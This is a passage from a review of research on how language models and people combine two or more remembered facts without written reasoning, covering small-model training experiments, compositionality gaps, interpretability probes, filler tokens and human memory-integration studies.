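Longer chains need far more practice, even when every fact is practised. For *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on questions of two, three and four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In their larger world, a question could start from any of 100 people and use any of 20 relations at each hop, giving 100 × 20<sup>*k*</sup> possible questions with *k* hops.

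After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. For three hops, 100,000 training questions gave 5% accuracy and 200,000 gave 95%. For four hops, a million gave 6% and 2 million gave 100%. The successful training sets contained a half, a quarter and an eighth of all possible questions, respectively, so the model generalised more from each example as the chains grew. It still needed more examples for longer chains because the number of possible questions grew faster than the required share fell.

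Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is a strong claim to base on three chain lengths. To test the cause, they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, and the model then learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The chain was still four facts long, so most of the growth came from the number of ways to combine relations. Starting with short chains and gradually adding longer ones reduced the amount of data needed but did not stop it from growing. The number of layers a model needs also grows roughly in proportion to the number of hops.

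Storage is another cost. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* estimated it by comparing how much models of different sizes could learn. Suppose there are *N* people, each with *R* relations to others. Identifying one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, so the storage needed is

- *NR* log₂ *N* to store each fact once,
- 2*NR* log₂ *N* to store each fact twice,
- *NR*² log₂ *N* to memorise every two-hop answer separately.

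With 250,000 people and 17 relations, that is about 305, 610 and 5,180 bits per person. Earlier work had found that models can store around 2 bits per weight. On that assumption, models that answered two-hop questions immediately had room to store each fact they had learned twice, while models that wrote out the intermediate step appeared to store each fact only once. This fits the second copy that Wang and colleagues described.

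The storage estimate is rough. The models had between 250,000 and 15 million weights, tiny by current standards, and stored only about 1.6 bits per weight when the researchers tested them on single facts. The researchers tried to read the bridge entity from the models' internal numbers and found no clear difference between models that chained facts and models that had memorised. The better evidence for two copies is that a model could use a fact only in positions where it had practised it, which doesn't depend on the storage estimate.

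### How far this carries to large models

The results with small models predict several of those with large ones. The failure with held-out fictional couples fits, because neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question. Llama's partial success with Nadia and Scala also fits, since pretraining may well have given it practice in using facts about Scala as a second step. But Llama combined the facts in only about one of every seven cases, whereas the small models succeeded over 80% of the time when they had practised using the second fact.

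Feng and colleagues' results show that the rule is less strict in a pretrained model. No two-hop question had used the new fact about the mayor of Tokyo, so a small model of ordinary design should have failed completely when that fact came second. OLMo-7b did worse when the fact came second than when it came first, but it still ranked the right answer near the top, perhaps because training on many different texts about Tokyo had prepared its upper layers to take in new facts about the city.

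Making a model larger probably doesn't solve the problem by itself. Larger models in Wang and colleagues' experiments learned in fewer steps but failed on the same questions, and the models trained on biographies scored 1% on held-out people whether they had 124 million or 774 million weights. Those are still very small models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* argues that more weights cannot make up for missing practice, but the study did not test this prediction on large models.

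The training text is a bigger difference. In the invented worlds, facts are random and the experimenter controls every combination. Ordinary documents often mention related facts together, and the same study leaves open whether this could replace explicit two-hop practice. A biography that mentions a woman's husband and then his home town might provide some of that practice even though it contains no questions. Nobody can easily measure how much such practice a large model has had with a given fact.

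If large models behave like the small ones, they should do best when their training text often uses the second fact to say something about a third thing. They should also do much worse on three hops than on two, because text that skips two intermediate steps is presumably rarer than text that skips one.

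## Questions about the real world put to large models without written reasoning

Large models already know many real facts, so researchers can ask them two-hop questions without teaching them the facts first. The usual measure is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong when it knows both facts.

*Layer-Order Inversion* gives counts for Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two, three and four hops. Of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, the model answered 609 correctly and 420 incorrectly, a gap of 420 / (609 + 420) = 41%. The gap excludes another 301 two-hop questions that the model failed and for which it lacked at least one fact. The gap was 59% at both three and four hops. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, the gap was 56% at two hops, 73% at three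 and 81% at four.

Press and colleagues found a gap of about 40% in GPT-3 models of very different sizes. The larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining the facts they knew. Similarly, *Omanic* (2026) reports that models answering directly got about 40% of multi-hop questions wrong even when they knew every fact needed. Writing out the steps made each step more reliable, but models still made more errors towards the end of a chain.

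In the earlier notation, the gap is 1 − *p* if combining the facts is the only way to get a right answer.

### Right answers without combining

A model can often answer a question about real facts correctly without combining them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Johansson is American, so her name has probably appeared alongside the answer many times in a model's training data. The United States would also be a sensible guess for anyone who didn't know when she was born. Correct answers reached in these ways make models look better at combining facts without written reasoning than they are. Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem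 by inventing facts, but models may combine newly taught facts less well than facts from pretraining.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. As Balesni and colleagues did with their real-world questions, they removed those a model could still answer when the first item or the first relation was left out. For example, they discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. It probably removed a larger share of the questions the models answered correctly, since they would have got many of the 82,020 wrong anyway.

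This check can miss some shortcuts. A model may fail on the strange phrase "the spouse of Imagine" but still use the link between the song and Yoko Ono when it sees the whole question. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training text. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts they knew about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. They did far better when they could write out their reasoning.

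The results with small models suggest one explanation. Ordinary text often mentions a person's country of birth and then gives another fact about that country, so a model gets practice in using the country's facts as a second step. Text rarely goes from a person to her year of birth and then to an unrelated event of that year. This may not be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues also found the bridge in the models' internal numbers more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well. With years, the large models may already be failing at the first step, whereas the small models usually found the bridge and failed afterwards.

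Shortcuts may inflate scores even more on long chains. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) discarded any chain in which Wikidata directly links two items that are not next to each other in the chain. On the remaining four-hop questions, three open models, all far larger than Llama 3 8B, answered at most 12% correctly, although they knew every fact involved. Llama answered 41% of MQuAKE's four-hop questions correctly. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the smaller, older model is unlikely to be that much better at silent reasoning. Many of its four-hop successes probably come from shortcuts or good guesses.

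### Looking for the steps inside the model

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to search for the two lookups inside six models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion weights. They ran a model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", copied its internal numbers at the word "Imagine", and substituted them for the numbers at a word in a second prompt. That prompt led the model to name and describe whatever the word stood for. If the model began to describe John Lennon, the copied numbers presumably represented him.

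The researchers recovered the bridge this way in 41% to 78% of cases, almost always from the lower layers first. The answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average, and the answer between layers 13 and 14. This order is consistent with the lower layers doing the first lookup and the upper layers the second.

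Biran and colleagues tested whether the order of the layers causes the failures, using questions that a model got wrong although it could supply each fact separately. They ran each question once, copied the internal numbers from a later layer, and ran it again with those numbers inserted at an earlier layer. The copied numbers then went through some of the same layers again, much as in looping, but without extra training. In 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the question, at least one such transfer produced the right answer.

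That range probably overstates how many failures come from finding the bridge too late. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and the researchers counted a failure as repaired if any pair worked. With so many attempts, some right answers could come from luck. It would be useful to compare how often the same procedure produces a particular wrong answer, such as another musician's wife. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers to use. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since the bridge appeared later on average in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

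Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, instead trace many failures to a later stage, when the model extracts the final answer and conflicting signals make the right one less likely. But their remedy is similar, since it lets lower layers use the internal numbers of higher ones.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied in more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes a single prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They trained a more readable replacement to imitate parts of the model, using 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how the features affected one another. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to make "Austin"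 more likely. Another path led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

The researchers then tested this in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features that they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step does affect the answer. The experiment suggests that a model can combine facts and use a shortcut in the same forward pass, but it does not show how much each contributes when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs. They chose cases where the method worked, and they say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

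Longer chains are harder to explain as one lookup after another. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. At two hops, the bridge appeared before the answer, as expected. But in Llama, the answer appeared earlier on longer chains, at layer 10.1 on average for two-hop questions, 4.6 for three-hop and 4.2 for four-hop. On the four-hop questions, the first bridge did not appear until layer 5.6. A model that worked through the chain in order could not reach the answer before the first bridge. GPT-J did not follow the same trend, as its answers first appeared at about layer 8 for two hops, layer 5 for three and layer 9 for four.

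The paper proposes that the lower layers recall many things connected with the words of the question, including possible answers, and that higher layers then select one of those answers. The paper compares this early recall to intuition and finds that it has more influence in weaker models and on longer chains. But Llama's correct answers to four-hop questions look suspiciously like shortcuts, and if a model took a shortcut, the answer could easily appear before the bridge. Repeating the measurement on questions filtered as strictly as those of Yang and colleagues would help show whether early recall also plays a part when models actually combine facts.

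### Filler tokens

A model that is not allowed to write out its reasoning can still benefit from filler tokens before its answer. These are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The model runs each filler token through all its layers, and attention lets later positions use what it computed at earlier ones, so it can do more computation before it answers.

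However, filler does not make the computation deeper. A written bridge feeds the upper layers' result back into the lower layers, which a fixed row of dots cannot do. Filler therefore should not help a model reach a second fact that is available only in layers below the one where it finds the bridge.

Filler can still improve accuracy considerably. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested commercial models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. An earlier test of commercial models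 found no benefit from filler, so these models may have only recently become able to use it.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in two open models, whose internal numbers they could inspect. In one task, the models had to give the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question did not help.

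The researchers then tried to work out what the models were computing at the filler positions. They ran the internal numbers at each layer and position through the model's final step for choosing a token, and subtracted what was common to all the questions. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to other language models, which acted as judges and tried to pick out the intermediate values. The best judge was right 82% to 94% of the time across both models and four kinds of task. Without a judge, the right value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases.

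They also checked whether the models used these values. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and copied the stored numbers at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer typically rose from about 96th place to 11th among DeepSeek's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore carried some of the computation, but usually not enough to determine the answer.

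In a task with several linked equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through DeepSeek's layers with filler as without it, but were spread across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computing over filler is more like an ordinary forward pass spread over more positions than like a chain of thought.

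### Where models stand now

Scores have risen quickly. On Greenblatt's questions, GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% right at two hops and 3.9% at three, where always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best results at the start of 2026, with 60% and 34% when given filler. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini's 60% is far higher than the 5% that earlier models scored when the bridge was a year. Most of the bridges in Greenblatt's questions were also numbers, but the questions were otherwise different.

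Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. These scores cover all the questions, whether or not the model could state each fact separately, so 60% accuracy does not mean a compositionality gap of 40%. Scores also depend on which facts are chosen. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on a selection of better-known ones.

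In another of Greenblatt's tests, models did much worse when one lookup depended on the result of another. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, 86% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can look up the two numbers at the same time, as the small models did when they compared ages, but it needs the sum before it can look up the element.

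Detkov and colleagues provide the best-controlled figures for current models. They tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using 200 chains of each length from one to six hops, and scored each model only on chains for which it could recall every fact. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. With four or more hops, they answered at most 12% correctly.

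The models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers gave every person and thing an invented name, so that memory could not help, and mixed in the facts from 16 other chains. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. Kimi answered 81% of the four-hop questions and 29% of the six-hop questions correctly. These models can therefore follow a chain of two or three hops without writing out the steps, and most of their difficulty at those lengths comes from retrieving the facts from their weights.

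When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, they answered 36% to 71% of six-hop questions correctly. That is more than the sum of their scores with the prompt alone and with memory alone. The two sources may support each other, although real names also make some answers easier to guess.

Having the facts in the prompt does not always make the task easy, however. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 points, listed as pairs of connected points. The same three models named a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. In this task, no word such as "spouse" or "birthplace" indicates which link to follow, and the model also has to rule out points it could reach in one step.

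Nobody seems to have published equally well controlled figures for the newest closed models. Informal tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. It still gets some wrong. The limits that Detkov and colleagues measured in open models may therefore be too low for the strongest current models.

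## People who read two related facts minutes apart

People who read each fact only once get about half the answers right, on average, on a task similar to the two-hop test. The psychologist Patricia Bauer and her colleagues at Emory University developed the task, first with children. They call the ability it tests self-derivation through memory integration, which means working out a fact from other facts instead of reading or hearing it.

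Bauer (2021), in *We Know More Than We Ever Learned*, divides the process into five steps. A reader first learns that apple seeds are called pips. When she later reads that pips contain cyanide, the word "pips" reminds her of the first fact, and she links the two in memory. When someone asks what apple seeds contain, she selects the relevant part of what she remembers and works out the answer.

In the adult version, Varga and Manns showed 80 students 30 pairs of true but obscure facts, one word at a time for 400 milliseconds each. The two facts in a pair ended in the same word, such as "pips". After each fact, the screen stayed blank for two seconds, and then the students pressed a button to say whether they had already known it. All 60 facts took about ten minutes, and two to four others came between the two facts in a pair, so the two were usually less than a minute apart. The students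 then filled in questionnaires for five to ten minutes before the test, in which they completed sentences such as "Apple seeds contain ..." with no time limit and no hint that any of the facts belonged together. If a student gave a sensible word that did not require both facts, the experimenter asked for another.

### How often students succeed

The 80 students came from a group of 117 whose scores appear in *Young adults self-derive and retain new factual knowledge through memory integration* (Varga and Bauer, 2017). The full group averaged 50% correct, but individual scores ranged from 3% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues tested adults aged up to 35 in Toronto on the same pairs, and their groups averaged between 41% and 52%. Electrical stimulation of two brain regions involved in processing meaning did not raise the averages. People with higher estimated IQs tended to score higher, with correlations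 of 0.63 and 0.51 in the two experiments.

Some of these answers could be guesses, or things people already knew. To check, Varga and Bauer gave another 31 students both facts from 15 pairs but only one fact from each of the other 15. The students did far better when they had read both. Wilson (2019), in *Learning in Leaps*, puts the usual scores in such experiments at 15–20% with one fact and 40–50% with both. If we use the one-fact score as the guessing rate in the formula for lucky guesses, a score of 50% with both facts means that students combined them for roughly 40% of the pairs.

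In an earlier experiment by Bauer and Jackson, which Varga and Bauer describe, people chose the missing word from four options. They were right 56% of the time after reading both facts and 27% after reading one. The same correction also gives 40% here.

The 40% is a share of all the pairs, including those for which a student had forgotten one of the facts. A human figure comparable to the compositionality gap would have to exclude those pairs, but Varga and Bauer did not test whether students remembered the individual facts. If students remembered both facts for 80% of the pairs, they combined the facts in about half of those pairs. If they remembered both for only 50%, they combined them in about 80% of those pairs. People could therefore be either mediocre or very good at combining facts they remember, and the adult scores would fit both possibilities.

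Research with children gives a better idea of which is right. Bauer reports that eight-year-olds remembered both facts 88% of the time and answered 75% of the questions correctly. If they succeeded only when they remembered both facts, they combined them in about 85% of the cases where they could. This estimate is probably somewhat too high. Some correct answers may have been guesses. In addition, *The Whole is Greater than the Sum of its Parts*, a study of six-year-olds, suggests that combining two facts helps children remember them. A child who fails to combine two facts may then forget one of them, and the calculation would leave out her failure.

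### What happens on reading the second fact

Varga and Manns used scalp electrodes to record the students' brain activity during the reading phase. They measured how closely the alpha rhythm (9 to 12 cycles per second) was synchronized between electrodes. They then compared the 40 students who later scored highest with the 40 who scored lowest.

In the high scorers, the rhythms were more closely synchronized after the second fact of a pair than after the first, and the difference was larger than in the low scorers. This difference appeared towards the back and sides of the head about 1.2 seconds after the last word came up, and at the front by about 2 seconds. Varga and Manns suggest that the high scorers recalled the first fact in response to the second, then linked the two. The pattern was different when the researchers divided the students by working memory instead, so a general difference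 in mental capacity probably does not explain the result.

This comparison is between people, though, so it cannot show that a student answered correctly about the particular pairs that produced the response. Wilson describes an earlier analysis by Varga and Bauer that sorted the recordings by question. Brain activity during the second fact differed depending on whether the student later answered that question correctly. So at least some of the combining seems to happen during reading, although students may still need the question to finish it.

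The answer times do not show whether students had linked the facts before they were asked the question. Students took 4.5 seconds on average when they were right and 13.5 seconds when they were wrong, and those with higher scores were faster on their correct answers. The higher scorers may have linked the facts earlier, or they may have remembered them better. Even 4.5 seconds is long enough to go through both facts in inner speech.

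### Children, prompts and delay

In the original experiment, reported in *Going Beyond the Facts* (Bauer and San Souci, 2010), children heard a story in which a ladybug learned that dolphins live in groups called pods, and about 15 minutes later, another in which it learned that dolphins communicate by clicking and squeaking. The experimenter then asked how a pod talks. Ten of 15 six-year-olds answered correctly, but only two of 15 four-year-olds did. When children had heard only one of the two facts, 17% of six-year-olds and no four-year-olds answered correctly.

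The six-year-olds who succeeded usually remembered both facts, so the younger children may have failed partly because they forgot one. With extra exposure to the facts, the four-year-olds' success rate rose from 13% to 33%. Hoffmann, in *Component Processes Involved in Self-Derivation of New Knowledge in 4-Year-Olds*, had each pair of stories read twice and found a similar rate, 31%. Asking the children to recall the individual facts just before the test made no difference.

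Four-year-olds also have trouble working out which facts matter. Bauer describes an experiment in which they learned either the two dolphin facts they needed to answer the questions or those two plus two others, about fins and sleep. With only the necessary facts, they answered 13% of open questions correctly and chose the right answer from a list 50% of the time. With all four, they answered no open questions correctly and did no better than chance on the list.

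Even at eight, children seem to need a prompt to recall the first fact and connect it with the second. Adults often do this unprompted, though prompts still help them. Wilson gave 28 students chains of three facts, such as that apricots are also called golden apples, that the seeds of golden apples taste like almonds, and that fruit seeds that taste like almonds are called stones. The first two facts imply that apricot seeds taste like almonds, and the third then implies that apricot seeds are called stones. For half of the chains, the students answered a question that prompted them to combine the first two facts before they learned the third. For the other half, they answered a question on a related subject. The students did better with the prompt. A student who answers the first question has put the intermediate conclusion into words, much as a model does in a chain of thought. Without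 the prompt, the task is closer to a three-hop question.

Students in *Integrating educational knowledge* (van Kesteren, Krabbendam and Meeter, 2018) were given a stronger instruction but still often failed to connect what they had learned. They first learned to associate unfamiliar terms from their university courses with pictures, and recalled about 97% of the pictures when tested. They then saw each term with a description, and the researchers told them to bring the picture back to mind and rate how strongly they had done so. When later shown only the description, they recalled about 60% of the pictures that fitted it and about 41% of those that did not.

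The students recalled more pictures when they had given higher ratings. This may be because bringing the picture to mind creates the link, or because well-learned pictures are easier both to bring to mind and to recall later. When the students chose the picture from a set of options, they were right at least 90% of the time, so much of the difficulty was in producing the answer.

In *The Whole is Greater than the Sum of its Parts*, six-year-olds were much less successful at combining two facts if there was a delay between the facts, or between the facts and the test. But once they had combined the facts, they could still remember the result a week later.

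Adults remember their conclusions fairly well too. When Varga and Bauer repeated the test after a week, the students' average fell only from 50% to 42%. Given four options for each question they missed, they chose correctly 51% of the time. But they had already answered the same questions in the first session and could have been remembering their answers, so the experiment does not show whether adults could combine the facts for the first time after a week.

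### Facts in ordinary reading

Ending two facts with the same word draws attention to their connection, but everyday texts rarely do this. *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions* (Cronin-Golomb and Bauer, 2022) used three online museum exhibits that staff had created for the public, averaging nearly 1,000 words each. One exhibit explained that the strawberry is also called the heart-berry and, elsewhere, that the Iroquois believed Sky Woman brought the strawberry to earth. Students read the exhibits without expecting a test and were later asked who brought the heart-berry to earth.

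They could answer such questions, though recalling facts stated directly in the exhibits was easier. So people can combine facts even when the sentences stating them don't match. But the exhibits also differed from the lists in length, subject and layout, so comparing the two cannot show how much the shared last word helps.

The researchers also tested two kinds of review by having one group summarise each exhibit from memory and another retype the first group's summaries. On average, neither group did better than students who had retyped an unrelated poem. Students who included more ideas in their own summaries did better on the test, whereas retyping the same ideas did not predict success. This may only mean that people who remember more of what they read also write fuller summaries.

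### How fair the comparison with models is

The models most comparable to the students learned about fictional couples, such as Russ and Hay, from separate documents and scored at chance when they answered immediately. The students' 50% looks much better, but the tests differed in several ways.

| | Students | Models | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to each fact | One reading | 30 wordings | Models |
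| Practice in combining facts | None | Answered two-hop questions about 450 other people | Models |
| Question | Does not mention how the facts connect | Names both relations | Models |
| Distance between the facts | Two to four other facts in one list | Separate documents | Students |
| Wording | Both facts end in the bridge entity | Bridge entity ends one fact and begins the other | Probably students |
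| Subject matter | Real things, some of them already known | Invented people | Students |
| Time to answer | Unlimited, with inner speech | One forward pass before the first token | Students |

The question about Russ spells out both steps, finding his spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. "Apple seeds contain ..." names the first item and indicates the kind of answer needed, but gives no instruction to think of another name for apple seeds. Those cues still make the test easier than noticing the danger of apple seeds unprompted.

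The distance between the facts matters. For a model, a list with two to four other facts between the paired facts is more like one document than two. Llama could also beat chance when both facts were in one document. The children's stories are more like separate documents, since they were 15 minutes apart with other activities in between. But both stories in a pair had the same character, which may have helped children connect them.

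The students had one disadvantage that the table doesn't show. Models had some success when they already knew the bridge entity well, as with Scala. Many students knew about apple seeds and cyanide but may never have heard apple seeds called pips. For them, the bridge was a new name that appeared in only two of the facts they read, much like Hay. If they could still combine those facts, people don't need the long experience with a bridge entity that models seem to need when they answer immediately. Varga and Bauer did not separate pairs with familiar bridges from pairs with new ones, so their averages don't show whether students could do this.

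Time and inner speech could still explain the students' whole advantage, since the same models did well when they could write out the spouse's name first. The students did not clearly outperform the models in that condition, and their lower scores may largely reflect facts they had read once and forgotten.

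## People who learn overlapping pairs: when the inference is made and whether they notice it

The associative inference task makes it easier to tell whether people have forgotten what they learned or failed to combine it. It uses arbitrary pairs of pictures instead of facts. A participant learns that a lemon (A) goes with a particular face (B), and a few pairs later that the same face goes with a hammer (C). The face is the bridge entity. At test, she sees the lemon and must choose between the hammer and another object that she has seen equally often, but with a different face. The researchers also test her on A–B and B–C directly. Because the pairings are random, she can't have learned the answer elsewhere. She answers by pressing a button and says nothing aloud, but she may still use inner speech.

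Shing and colleagues ran this task with 25 children aged 9–10, 23 teenagers aged 12–13 and 20 adults aged 19–25. The participants saw each pair for five seconds, took a five-minute break and then answered without a time limit. They knew from the start that the test would include indirect pairs. When they got both direct pairs right, they chose the correct indirect object 80% of the time on average, compared with 84% for pairs that shared no face with any other pair. Adults did better than teenagers, who did better than children, but the gap between these two scores did not differ significantly with age.

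With two options, a guess is right half the time, so a score of 80% means people combined the pairs in about 60% of these cases. Guessing also affects the direct pairs. The children got both right in 17 of 32 cases on average, and guessing alone would give 8. If they remembered each pair independently, they knew both in about 7 of those 17 cases. By the same calculation, the adults knew both in 24 of the 28 cases where they got both right. The children may therefore be better at combining pairs they remember than their scores suggest.

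Kumaran and McClelland, in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories* (2012), describe a similar experiment by Zeithamova and Preston (2010) with 23 adults. Participants again chose between two options, and were correct on 82% of direct pairs and 64% of indirect ones. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean they remembered about 64% of the direct pairs and made the inference in about 28% of cases. If they remembered each direct pair independently, they remembered both pairs needed for an inference in about 41% of cases, and made the inference in roughly two thirds of those.

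Individual scores on the indirect pairs ranged from 47% to 90%. The 12 people who scored reliably above chance averaged 73%, and the other 11 averaged 54%. The two groups' scores on direct pairs were much closer, at 85% and 77%. The same calculation suggests that the better group combined nearly all the pairs they remembered, and the other group only about a quarter. This exaggerates the difference, because people who guessed luckily on the indirect pairs were more likely to be in the better group. Still, forgetting probably explains only part of the gap between the groups.

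### During learning or at the test

Suppose people learn to pair a face with a lemon, and later the same face with a hammer. They might link the lemon and the hammer while learning the second pair. Seeing the face with the hammer would remind them of the lemon, and they would then store the two objects together. Or they might keep two separate memories and work out the link only when someone asks. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these accounts using their different predictions about speed, brain activity and errors.

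| | Link formed while learning B–C | Link worked out at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | About as fast as for a direct pair | Slower than for a direct pair |
| Brain activity | Signs of A returning during B–C predict success | Activity during the test predicts success |
| Errors | People may mistake an inferred link for one they saw, or know A–C after forgetting a direct pair | People fail if they have lost either direct pair |

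The response times suggest that people make at least part of the inference at the test. In the experiment by Shing and colleagues, adults took 0.7 seconds longer on indirect pairs than on ordinary ones, teenagers 0.5 seconds longer and children 1.4 seconds longer. From the first of four rounds to the last, the average time for indirect pairs fell from 3.9 to 2.9 seconds, while the time for ordinary pairs hardly changed. Once people knew they would be tested on indirect pairs, they may have started linking the pairs as they learned them, or they may just have got used to an unusual question.

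Shing and colleagues suggest that children rely more on working out the link at the test, while adults more often form a combined memory. The evidence for this is weak. The difference in extra time between children and adults was not statistically significant. The researchers also cite a stronger correlation between scores on direct and indirect pairs in adults (0.75) than in children (0.10). But working out the link at the test requires remembering both direct pairs, so it should also produce a strong correlation. The children's many lucky guesses would also have weakened their correlation.

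Brain scans give better evidence that something relevant to the inference happens during learning. Most of these studies look at the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. Zeithamova and Preston found more activity there while people learned B–C if they later got A–C right. Activity while they learned A–B showed no such difference.

Shohamy and Wagner (2008), in *Integrating Memories in the Human Brain*, found a similar pattern in a related task. People learned that two faces went with the same scene and that one of the faces also went with a second scene. The test was whether they would also match the other face with the second scene. After seeing each pair eight times, they knew over 90% of the studied pairs, but their scores on the untaught matches ranged from 38% to over 90%. In the half who scored higher on the untaught matches, activity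 in the hippocampus and the midbrain rose during training. Shohamy and Wagner propose that these people were building combined memories as they learned.

Learning a new pair also seems to affect memory of an older, overlapping pair. Kuhl, Shah and colleagues (2010), in *Resistance to forgetting associated with hippocampus-mediated reactivation during new learning*, found that responses in the hippocampus during new learning predicted how well people retained the older material. This fits the idea that the face brings the lemon back to mind, but someone can be reminded of the lemon without storing a link between it and the hammer.

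Other results favour the view that people make the inference during the test. Berens and Bird (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in generalizing configural relationships*, scanned people during both stages of a task like Shohamy and Wagner's. People with more activity in the hippocampus during the test scored higher, but so did people with more activity in the same region late in learning. *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* (2024) reports that learning two pairs in the same context made the inference easier, but only when that context was present again at the test. If people had already stored the link, they should have needed the context less, although a reminder can also help someone recall a stored link.

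The way people learn the pairs may also matter. *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* (2015) found signs of combined memories only when people already knew A–B well by the time they first saw B–C. When people studied the two kinds of pair mixed together, they still knew A–B only weakly when B–C first appeared, and they tended to keep the pairs separate in memory. People may therefore use both methods, depending on how well they know the first pair when they see the second.

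### What the errors show

If people combine memories, they should confuse what they inferred with what they experienced. *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* (2021) gives the example of hearing that Kyle, a friend from New York, is going to the Jersey Shore for the summer. You might assume that Brad, another friend from New York, is going too, and later remember both of them telling you.

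People do lose details in these tasks. In four experiments reported in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* (2016), participants could infer A–C but were near chance at judging which episode a B–C pair had come from. They remembered the episodes of A–B pairs better. Better memory for the episodes went with better inference. One would expect the opposite if people inferred A–C by merging the episodes and losing track of them, although merging could also explain the confusion about B–C pairs. A model that keeps the episodes separate and combines them at the test could account for the pattern.

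### Retrieved items as new cues

That kind of model comes from Kumaran and McClelland, who wanted to explain how separate memories could support an inference. Many theories hold that the hippocampus stores similar events in very different patterns of activity, which stops people from confusing where they parked today with where they parked yesterday. But two memories with nothing in common seem hard to connect. Their model, REMERGE, has one unit for each item and one for each pair it has learned. Each pair unit has two-way connections with its two items, but the lemon and the hammer are not directly connected.

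Suppose the model has also learned that a shoe goes with a second face. At the test, it receives the lemon, the hammer and the shoe as input. Each of these activates one pair unit, lemon–first face, hammer–first face or shoe–second face. The pair units compete, and the activity *y* of each depends on its input *n*:

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*n*<sub>*i*</sub>/*T*) / (*C*<sup>1/*T*</sup> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*n*<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*)).

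The constant *C* keeps every unit's activity low when the input matches nothing in memory. *T* sets how strongly the best match suppresses the others, and a higher value lets several related memories stay active together. At this stage the three inputs are equal, so the three activities are equal whatever the values of *T* and *C*, and the model does not favor the hammer over the shoe.

The pair units then send activity back to their items. The first face receives activity from two pairs and the second from only one, so the first becomes more active. It acts as a cue, as if it had been on the screen, and strengthens the two pairs that contain it. Those pairs suppress the shoe's pair, so the model chooses the hammer.

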